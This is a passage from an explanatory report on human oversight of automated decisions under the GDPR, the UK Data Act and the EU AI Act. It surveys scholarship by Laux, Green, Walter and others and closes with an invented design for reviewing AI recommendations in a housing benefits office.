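Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Organisations may make such decisions only in certain circumstances, such as when a law with suitable safeguards authorises them. The restriction does not apply if a person is genuinely involved in the decision, so organisations have an incentive to say that their reviewers influence decisions.

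European regulators stated in guidelines revised in 2018 that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by inventing human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The review must be more than a token gesture, so someone who routinely applies the machine's result without influencing it does not count as human involvement.

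In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to deal with someone. Having an employee make the final decision does not change this if the score largely determines the outcome.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the UK's version of Article 22. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and when judging this, organisations must consider how far profiling determined the outcome. The Act also allows solely automated decisions in more circumstances, provided people can obtain human intervention and contest the result. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office revised its AI guidance in 2023, before the Act. That guidance resembles the European guidelines but adds that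 reviewers should weigh up and interpret the recommendation and consider other factors.

These tests are hard to apply using acceptance rates alone. The measures in the EDPS checklist would give a regulator better evidence, but the checklist is addressed to EU institutions, and the measures are recommended, not required.

### Planning for reviewers to fail

Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, argued in 2023 that oversight rules should start from the assumption that reviewers are fallible. Laux calls this "institutionalised distrust" and takes the idea from democracies, which hold elections and divide powers because any official might prove incompetent or corrupt.

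Laux distinguishes two roles for human overseers. In constitutive oversight, there is no decision until a person makes one, as when a judge reads a risk score and passes sentence. In corrective oversight, the machine's decision stands unless a person steps in. Laux proposes six principles for both: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency. In practice, an office might explain why it chose its reviewers, appoint them for a fixed term, spread decisions over several people, limit what each of them can decide, and let those affected see the arrangements and challenge the results.

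Laux's general idea fits the evidence well, since neither expertise nor good intentions reliably prevent automation bias. The support for some of the individual principles is weaker. Collective decisions did not help in the experiments where partners checked less or groups deferred to the AI more. Fixed terms might prevent complacency, but they would also remove people just as they learned where the system fails. Laux derived the principles from political theory, and nobody seems to have tested them together in an office that uses AI.

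Laux also contributed to *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a 2026 framework by Gaube and colleagues that grew out of a seminar of researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. The framework treats oversight as a deliberate activity, so an organisation has to assign people to it and train them.

Gaube and colleagues also describe three increasingly demanding standards for human oversight. The lowest is handover, where a person can take over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The next is error detection, where the person identifies wrong outputs and decides whether to override them. The highest is synergy, where the person corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, ideally so that the two together outperform either alone. Reviewer B, in the example of 1,000 decisions, was good at detecting errors but fell well short of synergy because they overrode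 so many correct outputs. Article 14 does not specify which of these standards "effectively" refers to.

The framework separates the people who do a task with AI from those who oversee the task. For brain scans, a radiologist uses the AI, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and a safety officer watches for declining accuracy. The roles can overlap, since a radiologist who corrects the AI's report is also overseeing it, but separating them forces an organisation to ask whether anyone is checking the reviewers. Without such a structure, according to the framework, people can be responsible for preventing harm but have no means of doing so.

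### The objection that oversight rules do harm

Ben Green (not the Green who wrote about the Uber crash) raised a stronger objection in 2022, after examining 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. The policies can then do harm by making faulty or controversial systems look acceptable. For example, an agency that would never let software refuse someone a benefit on its own may allow it if a person has to click "confirm".

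Oversight can also shift blame onto the person doing it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples to protect the passengers. In the Uber case, a prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for charging the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, but the NTSB had also criticised how Uber organised the job.

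Green's evidence that people oversee algorithms badly is stronger than the evidence that oversight policies legitimise the algorithms. Finding a human oversight requirement in 41 policies does not show that agencies would have rejected the systems without it. The dispute depends mainly on whether they would have. A reviewer who catches a third of the errors without spoiling many correct decisions is an improvement if the agency would have bought the system anyway. But if the promise of a reviewer persuaded the agency to buy it, the policy is partly responsible for the two-thirds of errors that the reviewer misses.

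One reply is to test oversight before relying on it, as Walter (2023) proposes in *Human Oversight Done Right*. Green made a similar proposal, that agencies produce evidence for any oversight they plan and submit it for public approval before using an algorithm. Walter overstates their disagreement by reading Green as wanting to abandon human oversight, and responds that oversight sometimes works, citing the Allegheny screeners who resisted faulty scores.

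When the AI Act was still a draft, Walter wanted it to require a test of human oversight for each high-risk use. At its simplest, the test would compare outcomes under human oversight with what would have happened if nobody had intervened. Where possible, it would also check whether reviewers improve when told how their past decisions turned out. Walter describes an experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which feedback helped more people notice an algorithm's bias and improved their decisions on average. Explaining the algorithm also helped more people notice the bias, but did not improve their decisions on average.

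If the test shows that human oversight fails, Walter proposes that the law limit or prohibit it. An article in The Parliament Magazine, which calls for randomised trials of oversight, instead recommends that the system not be used in its current form if people can't prevent its biases. These two responses would have had different effects in the study of bail decisions. Most judges' overrides made outcomes worse, so limiting overrides would have reduced misconduct, while withdrawing the algorithm would have left the decisions to the same judges. But in the EU, a court that removed its judges' discretion would probably be making solely automated decisions, which Article 22 of the GDPR restricts.

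Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 of the EU AI Act now requires a test of whether people can catch a system's mistakes. Adding one to the conformity assessment before a system goes on sale, the obvious place for it, would have two weaknesses. First, providers carry out that assessment themselves for most stand-alone systems, so a company would be testing whether people can catch its own product's mistakes. Second, a provider's trial with rested volunteers would not show how a deployer's staff perform with a backlog and a supervisor who dislikes overrides, so the deployer would have to repeat the test with its own reviewers.

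### A design for a benefits office

In this invented example, an office in an EU country decides 1,000 housing benefit applications a week. An AI system reads each file and recommends granting or refusing the claim. It recommends 200 refusals, 20 of them wrong, and 800 grants, 16 of them wrong. The office cares most about wrong refusals, because they can leave people unable to pay the rent.

Trained caseworkers with the power to decide a claim review every case in which the AI recommends refusal. Under the GDPR, the office could leave refusals or grants to the AI only if an exception applied, most likely a national law that authorised it. Grants are covered because awarding a benefit also has legal effects. This design assumes that such a law exists for grants but not for refusals. Without the law for grants, caseworkers would have to review all 1,000 cases.

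The caseworker reads the file and records a decision and the main reason for it before seeing the AI's recommendation. Caseworkers don't revise their decision afterwards, because in experiments judging first has not reliably improved people's final answers. The computer compares the decision with the AI's recommendation. If they match, the decision goes out, and if they differ, a second caseworker decides. Agudo and colleagues suggested a similar arrangement.

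If the office sent caseworkers only the files in which the AI recommended refusal, they would know its recommendation for every file. The office therefore adds 200 randomly chosen files in which it recommended a grant, so that only half of the files carry a recommendation to refuse. This doubles the number of first reviews from 200 to 400, but it also lets the office check a quarter of the recommended grants.

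The second caseworker sees both answers in the same short format, with page references and no indication of which came from the AI. Ideally, this person has different experience from the first caseworker, such as working on appeals. Choosing people by sex or ethnicity instead could break discrimination law, and little evidence supports it.

Suppose the first caseworkers disagree with 70% of the AI's wrong recommendations and 10% of its right ones, and the second caseworkers decide 90% of disputed cases correctly. About 54 cases a week would go to a second caseworker. Wrong refusals would fall from 20 to about nine, and wrong grants from 16 to about 15. Two of the nine would be new errors, made when both caseworkers wrongly reject a sampled grant. The office could avoid these by paying all the sampled grants and using the caseworkers' answers only for measurement.

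The 70% rate is the weakest assumption, because a file that misleads the AI may well mislead the caseworker too. At 40%, wrong refusals fall only to about 15.

Any caseworker can put a case on hold. A named manager, or a deputy when that manager is away, can suspend the AI for the whole office. Neither the manager nor the deputy should have a target for clearing the backlog, because suspending the AI will increase it. The office also needs enough staff to handle urgent claims without the AI, or nobody will dare to suspend it. The office sets a threshold in advance, such as a share of wrong refusals in the weekly audit. If the threshold is exceeded, the manager must suspend the AI or explain in writing why not.

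Each week, the office has auditors reopen 20 randomly chosen refusals on which the AI and the caseworker agreed, because comparing their decisions cannot reveal errors they share. In the example, six of 168 such refusals are wrong, or 3.6%, and a year of audits would estimate that rate to within about one percentage point. The office also adds fictitious applications with known errors to the queue, and gives the same ones to several caseworkers to see whether they tend to miss the same errors. Caseworkers learn the results of audits and appeals in their own cases.

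Appeals alone would be a poor measure because many people who are wrongly refused never appeal. Appeals can also take longer than the six months for which the AI Act requires logs to be kept, so the office keeps caseworkers' first answers until the appeal deadline has passed.

| Choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Competent, trained caseworkers with authority and support | Required by law once Article 26 applies |
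| A person decides every refusal | Required by law, unless an exception in the GDPR applies |
| Caseworkers judge before seeing the AI's answer | Judgement; evidence of better final decisions is mixed |
| Random grants mixed in with the refusals | Judgement |
| A second caseworker settles disagreements | Some supporting evidence, from one laboratory study |
| The second caseworker has different experience | Judgement; indirect evidence from peer review |
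| The second caseworker doesn't know which answer is the AI's | Judgement |
| Power to override and stop the system | Required by law once Article 14 applies |
| The manager who can stop it has no backlog target | Judgement, in line with bank guidance on conflicts of interest |
| A threshold for suspension, set in advance | Judgement |
| Logs kept for at least six months | Required by law once Article 26 applies |
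| Random audits and planted errors | Supported by evidence, as ways of measuring reviewers |
| Feedback to caseworkers on outcomes | Some supporting evidence |

As a public body, the office will also have to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before using it and describe its oversight arrangements in that assessment. The assessment could include a three-month trial in which caseworkers handle a random tenth of applications without the AI, and auditors check samples from both groups without knowing which is which. If the caseworkers working alone wrongly refused a smaller share of applicants, the office would have good reason to stop using the AI for refusals.
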